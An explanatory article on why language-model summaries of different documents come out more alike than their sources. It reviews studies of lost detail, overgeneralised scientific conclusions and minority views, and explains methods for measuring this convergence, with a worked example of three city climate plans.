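# Why AI summaries of different sources come out alike, and how to keep the differences

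## What it means for summaries of different sources to converge

Summaries of different sources have converged when they are more alike than the sources themselves. This can happen when people give a language model a stack of documents, such as consultation responses, annual reports or product reviews, and ask it to summarise each one or compare them. The results are usually fluent and often accurate line by line, but they can cover the same broad themes in such similar words that any summary could describe any of the documents. Researchers also call this homogenisation, a word they use for two other things as well, so much of the evidence is easy to misread.

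Suppose three cities, A, B and C, have each published a climate plan with six key points, where a key point is one separate claim, aim or finding. Three of the points appear in all three plans, and each plan's other three appear only in that plan, so there are twelve different points in total. The letters in each point's label show which plans contain it.

| Label | Found in | Key point |
|---|---|---|
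| ABC1 | All three plans | Reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 |
| ABC2 | All three plans | Make it easier to travel by public transport, on foot and by bicycle |
| ABC3 | All three plans | Involve residents in carrying out the plan |
| A1 | Plan A | Build a 4.2-kilometre sea wall by 2031, at a cost of €180 million |
| A2 | Plan A | Offer to buy 640 homes in the flood zone, with no obligation to sell |
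| A3 | Plan A | From 2028, allow no new buildings on land less than 3 metres above sea level |
| B1 | Plan B | Connect 38,000 flats to a district heating network by 2033, at a cost of €240 million |
| B2 | Plan B | From 2029, ban gas boilers in new buildings, except hospitals |
| B3 | Plan B | Insulate 9,000 council homes by 2030, if the national government pays half |
| C1 | Plan C | Plant 25,000 street trees by 2030, half of them in the five hottest districts, at a cost of €45 million |
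| C2 | Plan C | Open 60 public cooling centres on days with a forecast above 35 °C |
| C3 | Plan C | Buy no carbon offsets (payments for emission cuts elsewhere), even if the city misses its target |

Suppose a model summarises plan A by saying that the city aims for net zero by 2050, with better public transport and close involvement of residents. This is accurate, but it is equally true of plans B and C, and a reader could not tell from it that plan A is largely about the sea.

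### How a model writes a summary

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), the model takes in the instruction, the source and whatever part of the summary it has already written, assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. In Barolo's illustration, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and ever smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The model chooses what to include and how to word it in the same pass, unless the user asks for a list of points first or the model reasons in writing before it answers. Barolo lists a pull towards average outputs among the limitations of this process, which favours patterns typical of the training text and under-represents rare perspectives.

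The probabilities come from pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers feed a model huge amounts of varied data to produce a base model. A base model for language has learned only to predict text, so given plan A, it might continue with another chapter of plan A. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, partly by training it on chosen examples and partly by rewarding good outputs. Researchers disagree about which stage causes mode collapse, in which a model gives a few likely answers far more often than the range of good answers warrants. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes it to post-training, while *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the tendency to base models and finds that later training can amplify it.

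A user with several sources can summarise them one by one or merge them. In the first case, each source gets its own request. The model summarising plan A has no access to B or C, so nothing in its input shows that the sea wall sets A apart and the net-zero target does not. Merging puts all the sources into one request and produces a single text, called a multi-document summary. Some methods combine the two approaches. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) compares merging all the speeches in a European Parliament debate at once with first summarising each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, and then combining the results.

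Only separate summaries, or the separate passages of a comparison, can converge. A merged summary is a single text, so it can't converge, but it can fail in an equivalent way by losing the differences between its sources. For example, it might say "the cities plan to adapt to climate risks" when one city plans to build a wall, another a heating network, and a third plans to plant a great many trees.

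### Three things that researchers call homogenisation

Most of the research is about one model repeating itself when given the same request many times. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. It measured how similar the answers were in meaning by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while one model's answers to the same request averaged more than 0.8 in 79% of cases.

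Giving similar answers each time is a fault when a request has many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor or a motto. It is closer to a virtue in a summary, since someone who asks twice for a summary of plan A should get the same points both times. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026), a study of how far people can trust summaries by language models, measures this sameness across repeated summaries of one document and calls it stability.

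The word also covers agreement between different models. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers fell into two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Across their requests, answers from two different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82. Different models also tend to summarise the same source alike. *References Matter* (2025) took three collections of documents that several people had each summarised, and added summaries by four language models. The models' summaries of a given document varied far less than the people's, above all in meaning and sentence structure. In one of the collections, human judges typically scored the models' summaries above the human ones, so similarity need not mean poor quality. But it does suggest that asking a second model may be a weak way to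 check what matters in a document.

Convergence here means that summaries of different sources grow alike, when the output ought to change with the input. A model that gives the same summary of plan A every time, and the same summary of plan B every time, doesn't have this problem if the two summaries differ as much as the plans do. Another model could word its answer differently on every run and still return the same themes of net zero, transport and residents for each of the three cities. High similarity among repeated answers to one prompt is therefore poor evidence about summaries of different texts, although the two kinds of similarity may share causes.

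Direct measurements of this kind of convergence are scarcer, and the closest ones come from studies of rewriting rather than summarising. In one such study, *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories, then tried to match each rewrite to its original by features of style, such as word length and letter patterns. The method found the right original for 14.3% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, 1.7% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.3% expected from random guessing.

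These low rates alone do not show that the stories converged. A model that changed every story in the same way and by the same amount would also move the rewrites far from their originals, but would leave them as different from one another as before. The spread of the stories is better evidence, and it shrank by 9% in Claude's rewrites, which is a modest convergence. The stories converged far more in style than in content, since rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for similarity to their originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts.

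A model's edits can also shift a text's meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays, written in 2021, for or against self-driving cars. The students had revised their essays in response to expert comments, and the researchers gave the original essays and the comments to three models. The students' revisions moved the essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' moved them further and in a common direction, into a region of the embedding map that no human essay occupied. Some of the models' edits changed an essay's conclusion, even when the model was told to correct only the grammar, and the essays generally moved towards supporting self-driving cars.

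A summary has to drop most of its source, so it can lose more distinctive content than a rewrite, which can keep everything. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a system that writes two-sentence summaries of groups of student posts. For each group, the model receives fifteen typical posts, along with five from other groups for contrast. The paper calls this contrast critical because it keeps all the summaries from collapsing into generic descriptions of student posts. This is a reason for a design choice, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison, but it fits the difficulty with summarising plan A alone, since a model needs to see other sources to identify what is distinctive about this one.

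### What the summaries lose

Distinguishing detail is any content or emphasis that makes one source different from the others in its set. It can disappear in four ways, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

Summaries most obviously lose specific points. Plan A's sea wall may be left out, or become "stronger flood protection", which any coastal city could claim. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) records a news summary in which "more than 200 people" became "a large crowd". *SAUCE* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's summaries of conversations also turned specific statements into more generic wording. Those summaries scored high on faithfulness and lower on coverage, so they were mostly accurate but left things out. In *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, most models' summaries had a lower density of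 named entities, such as people, places and organisations, than the human-written ones.

Missing limits on claims are harder to notice. In B3, City B's promise to insulate 9,000 council homes depends on the national government paying half. If a summary says only "City B will insulate 9,000 council homes", this tentative promise looks the same as a firm one in another city's plan. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE* why such gaps are hard to catch. The source may support every statement in a summary that still omits a decision, quantity, qualification or condition, and the omission leaves no words for a checker to examine.

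Merged summaries can also lose minority views, those held by few of the people or sources in the set. For example, only city C refuses to buy carbon offsets, and a merged summary of what "the cities" intend can easily leave that out. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that summaries of conflicting opinions often suggest a consensus that does not exist, because the method of combining the sources smooths the conflict away. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on public opinions about ten policy questions and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority positions.

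A summary may also contain all six points of plan A and still misrepresent it, by giving the €180 million wall and the involvement of residents half a sentence each. Such a summary loses the points' priority, meaning the weight the source gives to each one. Signs of priority include money, deadlines, space, order and strength of wording. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared the themes that people and GPT-4o drew from the same research material. The human analysts put emotional distress and personal context first, while the model's themes focused more on systems and procedures.

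Style, like emphasis, is part of how a source presents its content, but how much style matters varies widely. In van Nuenen's personal stories, the voice is a large part of what a reader wants. Summaries of three climate plans lose little by sharing a tone, and a shared layout makes them easier to compare.

### When summaries should be alike

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that whether similarity between outputs is a problem depends on the task. A model that answers every request for a joke with a knock-knock joke is not very useful, but a model asked repeatedly for the largest Spanish-speaking country should name the same one each time. They sort requests into eight types and specify which differences between answers a user would care about for each type. Summarising a given document is not one of the eight, but the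 same approach applies. Two summaries of plan A should contain the same main points, and a summary of plan A should differ from a summary of plan B where the plans differ.

All three cities aim for net zero by 2050, and a summariser who hid this to make their plans look more distinct would also be distorting them. If the cities had copied most of their plans from one template, accurate summaries would be nearly identical. The definition of convergence therefore compares how similar the summaries are with how similar the sources are, however similarity is measured. A high similarity score for the summaries alone cannot show that anything has gone wrong.

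What a summary should include also depends on the reader's question. A summary that gives only ABC1, ABC2 and ABC3 is a good answer for someone who asks what the three cities agree on, but a reader deciding which city's plan to fund, copy or oppose needs the other nine points, with their figures and conditions.

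## How to test whether summaries have become too alike

Summaries have become too alike when they resemble each other more than their sources do, so a test has to compare the sources as well as the summaries. The quickest check is to list the key points of every source and summary, then count how many the sources share and how many the summaries share. Asking a reader to guess which source a summary came from takes longer, and writing questions about each source to see whether a reader can answer them from its summary takes longest, but both catch losses that a count can miss.

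### Counting shared points

The overlap between two texts is the number of key points they share divided by the number of distinct points in the two together. Statisticians call this Jaccard similarity. It runs from 0, when the texts share no points, to 1, when they make the same points. Plans A and B have six points each and share three, so they contain nine distinct points and their overlap is 3/9, or 0.33. Plan C has the same overlap with each of them.

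The next step is to list the points in the summaries and repeat the calculation. The table compares the full plans with four pairs of summaries that a model might write.

| Texts compared | Points from plan A | Points from plan B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plans | All six | All six | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| Summaries of the shared themes | ABC1, ABC2, ABC3 | ABC1, ABC2, ABC3 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Summaries with one detail each | ABC1, ABC2, ABC3, A1 | ABC1, ABC2, ABC3, B1 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
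| Balanced summaries | ABC1, ABC2, A1, A2 | ABC1, ABC2, B1, B2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Summaries of mostly distinctive points | ABC1, A1, A2, A3 | ABC1, B1, B2, B3 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

Summaries that score 0.60 or 1.00 have converged, since they are more alike than the plans. Summaries that score 0.14 are less alike than the plans. They may suit a reader who wants contrasts, but they understate how much the cities agree.

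When each summary has only four points, sharing three instead of two raises the overlap from 0.33 to 0.60, so an average over many pairs is more reliable than the score for one pair. Shortening the sources also changes the score by itself. Four points drawn at random from each plan would have an average overlap of about 0.21, because the two draws would often pick different shared points. Comparing summaries only with the full sources can therefore hide a mild convergence.

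The count also depends on the rule for deciding when two wordings express the same point. If one summary mentions "stronger flood protection" and the other "cleaner heating", these count as different points and the overlap stays low, even though the summaries have left out the sea wall and the heating network. Under a stricter rule, which counts a point only if the summary keeps its figures and conditions, both vague phrases drop out and the overlap rises. It is best to settle the rule before reading the summaries. No version of the count reflects priority, since a €180 million wall and a passing remark each count as one point.

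### Comparing embeddings

Listing points by hand is slow for more than a few documents, so researchers usually compare embeddings. An embedding can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. For two embeddings u and v, the formula is:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the arrows, so that only direction counts. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. For a whole set of texts, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) averages the cosine similarity over every pair. Three plans make three pairs, and so do their three summaries. If the average is higher for the summaries than for the plans, the summaries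 have converged by this measure.

An embedding model with a short input limit might process only the opening of an 80-page plan, which is often the most generic part. The model in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025), for example, accepts at most 512 tokens, or about 400 words. Splitting the plan into passages, or embedding its list of key points, avoids this problem.

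Scores from different embedding models are not comparable either. In that model, random pairs of texts score close to 0, but in many others they typically score between 0.4 and 0.7. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean that two texts are closely related or unrelated, depending on the model. *LIDS* (2026) illustrates a similar problem with a different similarity measure. GPT-5's summaries of an article never scored below about 0.95 against it, but even a "random topic" summary, included as a weak benchmark, reached about 0.87.

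### Choosing a fair baseline

A high similarity score needs a baseline, because texts on the same subject score higher than unrelated texts even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this for answers to open-ended prompts in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used. This is one reason the two groups reached different conclusions. Three climate plans would likewise be scored as far more similar to each other than to a cookery book, even if they proposed different policies.

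Davey and colleagues gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 models, and used answers from about three people per prompt as a baseline. One model's repeated answers had an average similarity of 0.857, while different people's answers to the same prompts scored 0.657. The gap to explain is therefore 0.200, although 0.857 alone would suggest near-total repetition. In a second embedding space the gap was 0.143, so its size depends on the embedding space used, but it was positive in every language in both spaces.

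The models' answers were also about four times as long as the people's, which could have affected the comparison. Davey and colleagues checked by cutting every answer to 500 characters and measuring the overlap of four-character sequences, and the gap barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.138. Cutting texts this way doesn't work well for summaries, because the first 500 characters of a climate plan are not a fair sample of it.

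The sources are the natural baseline for summaries. They are already available, but they differ from the summaries in length and style as well as content. Human summaries of the same sources, written to the same length and for the same reader, avoid most of that problem. If people's summaries of the three plans are as alike as the model's, shortening probably explains the similarity. People vary in what they select, so each source needs at least two human summarisers. Another model is a poor substitute for a person, since *References Matter* found that different models' summaries of a document vary much less than different people's.

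Comparing each summary with its own source doesn't measure whether summaries have become more alike, because a generic summary of plan A would resemble plan A fairly well and plans B and C just as much. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between life narratives and their summaries, which is useful for finding out whose words a model changes most.

### What a single similarity score hides

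Even with a fair baseline, an embedding score combines several kinds of difference, such as meaning and style, in one number. It can therefore miss a substantial convergence in style when the meaning changes little. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three models polish human texts and compared each result with its original. The embedding similarity was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, so the content had apparently survived. Yet the texts' variance in writing complexity fell by between 21% and 50%, depending on the dataset and model.

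Surface differences can also make texts look more varied than they are. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' comments on student essays with experienced teachers' comments. The models' comments were 27–50% more similar to one another than the teachers' were. Many comments quoted the essays, so the researchers replaced quotations and suggested wordings with placeholders and measured again. The gap widened to 48–59%, because the quoted material had accounted for more of the apparent variety in the models' comments than in the teachers'.

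The same method works on summaries. Replacing "City A" and "City B" with "the city" shows whether the names were the main difference between the summaries. Figures and dates should stay in, since they are often the details that distinguish them.

Jain and colleagues compared these scores with human judgments by asking 11 people whether the answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Embedding scores correlated at about 0.8 with the majority view, and shared vocabulary at about 0.65. LLM judges (language models that score texts in place of human raters) reached 0.90 or more when the researchers told them which kind of difference mattered for each task. None of the tasks was summarising a document, but the result suggests that "do these two summaries give the city different priorities?" is a better question for a judge than "are these two summaries different?"

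### Asking a reader to identify the source

In a source-identification test, a reader matches an unlabelled summary to its source. The tester first removes names that would give the answer away, and the reader can consult the sources or lists of their key points. The result is easier to interpret than a similarity score, because a reader who can't match the summaries to their sources can't use them to choose between those sources.

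Suppose a tester shuffles 30 summaries, ten from each of three sources, and a reader tries to name the source of each. Random guessing would get 10 right on average, but it would get 14 or more right about 9% of the time and 15 or more about 4% of the time. A score of 15 is therefore fair evidence that the summaries carry some identifying information. It is still a poor score, because the reader named the wrong source for half the summaries.

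Thirty summaries give only a rough estimate. A score of 20 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 81%. A score of 10 is consistent with rates from about 19% to 51%, so it does not prove that the summaries are indistinguishable. These ranges also assume that the 30 guesses are independent, but one model's ten summaries of plan A may be nearly identical, in which case a reader who recognises one will recognise them all. Using one summary from each of 30 different sets of three sources would give much firmer evidence.

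The pattern of mistakes can be more useful than the total. If the reader's 18 correct answers include all ten for plan A but only four each for B and C, the summaries have probably kept the sea wall but lost the differences between the other two plans.

*GLIMPSE* (Darrin, Arous and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on peer reviews of machine-learning papers. Eight graduate students made 89 judgements in all. For each judgement, a student saw one summary and three reviews of the same paper, and either picked the matching review or answered that it was hard to guess. The student also copied out the passage that supported the choice, which helps a tester see what identified the source. The paper's own method selects sentences that point to one review rather than the others.

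| Kind of summary | Correct identifications | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences selected by *GLIMPSE* | 93.75% | 111 |
| Summary by a small Llama model | 85.18% | 1,920 |
| Output of a multi-document summariser | 0% | 268 |

The zero is below the rate for guessing, probably because readers could decline to guess. Three methods share 89 judgements, so the difference between 94% and 85% is only a few answers. A larger problem is that the Llama summaries were about 17 times as long as the *GLIMPSE* ones, so they had many more chances to include a giveaway phrase. But a method that copies sentences from a review lets readers match the exact words. A fair test would compare summaries of the same length and type.

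Darrin and colleagues also replaced the human readers with a program that matched each summary to the review with the most similar embedding. The program matched 76% of Llama's summaries correctly, against 66% for the best version of *GLIMPSE*. Randomly chosen sentences scored 46%, a more demanding baseline than the one in three expected from guessing. When the researchers divided the scores by summary length, Llama's lead disappeared.

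A correct identification shows that a summary contains at least one clue. The clue may be stylistic, or it may be trivial, such as the word "harbour" in an otherwise generic summary of plan A. Low scores can also mislead, because summaries of nearly identical sources should be hard to tell apart. Running the same test on human summaries shows what score is achievable.

### Measuring the information a summary carries

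The identification test has a counterpart in information theory. *COSMIC*, an early attempt to score summaries this way, estimates how much information they carry about their sources. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, use mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the source before reading the summary minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

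Here T is the source text, S is the summary and H is uncertainty. If a summary is equally likely to come from any of the three plans, the uncertainty about its source before anyone reads it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A summary that could only have come from plan A removes all of that uncertainty, while one that fits every plan equally well removes none. A summary that rules out plan C but fits A and B equally well leaves 1 bit, so it removes about 0.58 bits.

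*COSMIC* converts a large collection of sources and summaries into embeddings and uses them to estimate the mutual information between sources and summaries. The resulting score rates a summariser across the collection, so it can't be used to judge a single summary. The measure is justified by the idea that a summary should let someone do a task, such as deciding what topic the source covers, as well as they could with the source. Darrin and colleagues prove that, for any such task, the error rate of the best possible predictor is at most 1 − κeᴵ, where I is the mutual information and κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the summaries. This upper bound falls as the mutual information rises.

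Across a range of older summarisers, *COSMIC* correlated moderately with performance on four classification tasks, at 0.56 to 0.63. BERTScore, an established measure that compares word embeddings, did slightly better on all four, at 0.58 to 0.75. *COSMIC* was better at predicting how close a summary's embedding was to its source's, at 0.81 against BERTScore's 0.61.

This measure is useful for detecting convergence because a generic summary scores badly even if every statement in it is true. But a summary can identify its source without describing it. A "summary" consisting only of a unique serial number would carry complete information about which plan it came from. Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that artefacts no human would notice can similarly raise the score of an unintelligible summary.

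### Asking questions that the sources can answer

Source coverage shows exactly what a summary has left out, which similarity and identification do not. It is the share of questions answerable from the sources that a reader can also answer from the summary. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as covered only if the summary answers it and the answer matches the one in the source, so vague or wrong answers don't count.

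For plan A, a tester could write one question for each of the six points. A summary that gives only ABC1, ABC2 and ABC3 answers three of them, so its coverage is 50%. Coverage is 100% for the points that all the plans share and 0% for those found only in plan A, but the average hides this difference and can seem tolerable for a short text. Reporting the two figures separately makes source coverage a test for convergence, because a summariser that favours common themes will score much higher on the shared questions.

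The test can detect more when the questions are specific. A generic summary can answer "Does City A plan to improve its flood protection?" but not "What will City A build against flooding, by when and at what cost?" To detect missing conditions, the tester has to ask about them directly, for example "What does City B's promise to insulate 9,000 homes depend on?" Whoever writes the questions should work from the sources before seeing any summaries, or the questions will tend to follow what the summaries contain.

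Padmakumar and colleagues started with 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles. Most stories had three questions or fewer, which left some articles with none, so the researchers had GPT-4o write ten more questions for every article, or 100 per story. When GPT-4o summarised all ten articles in one step, its coverage was 55% on the original questions and 48% on the larger set. Because coverage depends on the questions used, a coverage figure is meaningful only alongside them, and summarisers should be compared on the same set.

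An LLM judge can do the marking, but a person should check a sample. In a check of 100 judgements, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 86.4% of the time on whether a summary answered a question, and 95.3% on whether the answer was correct. Asking narrow questions like these is probably safer than asking for an overall score. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) found that many measures, including strong LLM judges, failed simple tests in which the content of a summary changed. It also helps to ask the judge the questions without any summary, to find out which ones it can answer from general knowledge.

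Source coverage misses two kinds of error. A point counts fully even if the summary mentions it only in passing, so the score doesn't show whether the summary kept the source's priorities unless some questions ask what the source puts first. The score also ignores anything the summary adds, so a summary could score 100% and still contain an invented policy.

### The experiment that is still needed

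No known study directly measures whether summaries of different sources are more alike than the sources themselves. The closest evidence, such as Abdulhai and colleagues' study of essay edits, is about rewriting and may not apply to summaries.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. It needs many small sets of documents, each set on a single subject and preferably written before people began using chatbots to write. The peer reviews that Darrin and colleagues collected for *GLIMPSE* would suit it well. There are 28,062 reviews of 8,428 papers, all from 2017 to 2021. For a few hundred papers, several models and at least two people would summarise each review separately, to the same length and with the same instructions. Each model would summarise every review several times, so that the researchers could distinguish similarity between repeated summaries of one review from similarity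 between summaries of different reviews.

For each set, the researchers would then calculate the average overlap and embedding similarity among the reviews, among the human summaries and among the models' summaries. Each set should count as one observation, because the pairs within it are not independent. If the models' summaries were more alike than the reviews, they would have converged. If they were also more alike than the human summaries, shortening alone could not explain the convergence. To find out whether the summaries had lost content or only sounded the same, the researchers would check how many of the shared and distinctive points they covered.

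## What models leave out when they summarise one source

When a language model summarises a single source, it usually keeps the main subject but loses some of the limits, conditions and details that narrow the source's claims. Researchers have found such losses in summaries of scientific papers, novels, product reviews and financial filings, although how much is lost depends heavily on the model and the wording of the request. Most of these studies compare each summary with its own source, so they don't directly measure whether summaries of different sources come out alike. But they show which kinds of detail go missing, and sources on the same subject often differ mainly in those details.

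### Limits on scientific claims

A scientific finding normally applies to certain people, treated in a certain way, over a certain period. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether summaries keep such limits by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full articles about clinical studies. Two people classified the conclusions of every text as broad or restricted. A conclusion was broad if it made a claim about a whole category without giving a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective", reported results in the present tense, or recommended an action.

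Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the newer models' summaries had one when the researchers only asked for a summary, and how many did when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
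| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The study's headline figure is that the worst three models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. These percentages are increases in the number of broad conclusions over the original abstracts, from 26 more for DeepSeek with the plain request to 73 more for LLaMA 3.3 with the request for accuracy. The models rarely narrowed a conclusion. With the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed those of two.

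Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model given the request except Claude, and raised the odds overall by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have encouraged it, but they didn't test this explanation. Telling models to work step by step had no significant effect overall. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%, but many chat applications don't let users change this setting.

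People overgeneralise too, so the researchers also compared the models' summaries of the 100 clinical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise medical research for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. In summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times those in the experts' summaries. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is a smaller gap than "five times as often". If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would. The comparison left out Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. Writers with more reason to exaggerate, such as those in university press offices, might also have done worse than the experts.

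The classification is also strict. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" was enough to make a conclusion count as broad, though many readers would barely notice the change. The researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were true. *Generics in science communication* (2026) says a broad reading of a finding can be reasonable when other research supports it, but warns that chatbots may state findings more broadly than the scientists who made them would accept. All ten models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

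When a summary leaves out a study's limits, different studies can look the same. One of the summaries, by LLaMA 3.3, covered a trial of dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. It called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling their blood sugar, a much broader claim than the abstract made. The table compares the trial with an imaginary second trial of the same drug.

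| Detail | Actual trial | Imaginary trial |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg | 3 mg |
| Compared with | Placebo | Insulin |
| Length | 26 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Other diabetes drugs | With or without metformin or basal insulin | None |
| Effect on body mass index | None | Fell |

With its limits included, a summary of the actual trial might be "Over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their body mass index." Without them, it becomes "Dulaglutide is an effective treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes", which would summarise the imaginary trial equally well. A doctor choosing between dulaglutide and insulin could not tell from that summary that only one of the trials had compared them.

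### Models compared with human summarisers

Summaries also vary in how much of the important information they contain, and researchers have disagreed about whether models still do worse than people in this respect. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) concluded from readers' preference for models' summaries that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested that conclusion with five much stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers, recorded conference talks, European Union laws in 24 languages, and sets of news articles. Only the news task required merging several sources. For each of 1,820 items, three people read six unlabelled summaries, one by a person and five by the models. They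 rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six.

The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66–90% of comparisons. It scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, a modest but consistent gap on a five-point scale. GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people on coherence. The human summaries were more informative despite being shorter relative to their sources, so people seem to have chosen more useful content for the space. They also reorganised it more than the models, which kept closer to the order of the source.

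The models might have seen the published human summaries during training, so the researchers had people write 120 new ones without AI. With these, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets. The researchers also had the five models rate the summaries, excluding each model's ratings of its own work, and the models favoured the human summaries too. On research papers, the human lead in the models' informativeness ratings rose from 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers to 0.54 for the longest third. A model may therefore summarise a two-page submission well but still leave out much more than a person would from an 80-page plan.

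Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this gap because they asked readers for a single overall preference, which mixes how well a summary reads with how informative it is. In one set of 120 items, human summaries beat model summaries 71% of the time on informativeness but only 42% of the time on coherence. A reader who judged mainly by how smoothly the text read would usually have picked the model's summary. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly, since its own readers preferred the human summaries overall too. They also had to rate informativeness and faithfulness, which may have drawn their attention to content.

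The method of checking facts can also favour models. When a claim counted as accurate only if the source supported it, human summaries of research papers scored 0.69 for factual accuracy, while the models scored 0.72–0.75. The human writers had added true background that was not in the papers. Their score recovered when the check also accepted evidence from the web.

*References Matter* found little difference in quality between human and model summaries. Its three judges rated the human summaries 4.22 out of 5 for relevance on average, while the four models' averages ranged from 4.07 to 4.26. But each summary was a single sentence, which leaves little room for one writer to cover more than another. The two results are compatible if people do better mainly when they have a lot of material to choose from.

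Liu and colleagues also asked each model to write an abstract of their own paper, which was not yet public, and found eight errors across the five abstracts. In two of the errors, a model replaced a specific name with a more ordinary one. Claude's abstract said the paper measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, when it had used the less well-known Krippendorff's alpha. Gemini's changed the name of a checking method from "FaStFact" to "FactCheck". Eight errors are too few to establish a pattern, but substitutions like these are hard to spot because the false detail looks as precise as the true one.

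### Similar summaries from different models

On every dataset, summaries from all five of Liu and colleagues' models had a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences than the human ones. This suggests a shared style, but it doesn't show how similar the models' styles are, because two writers can both use simple sentences and still write very differently.

*References Matter* compared models with each other and found less variety among them than among people. The researchers scored summaries of 100 news articles by how many words they shared with human summaries of the same article. On average, the scores of the eleven human summaries of an article spanned about 35 points out of 100. The scores of 20 summarisation systems, most of them older than today's language models, spanned less than 20 points, and those of the four language models spanned much less. The human and machine scores used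 slightly different sets of summaries for comparison, so the gap is approximate.

Instructions may explain some of this agreement. The models all received the same prompt for each collection, and people also wrote more similar summaries in the collection with the strictest guidelines. A fair comparison of how much human and machine summaries vary would require giving people and models the same instructions.

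### Style changes more than content in rewriting

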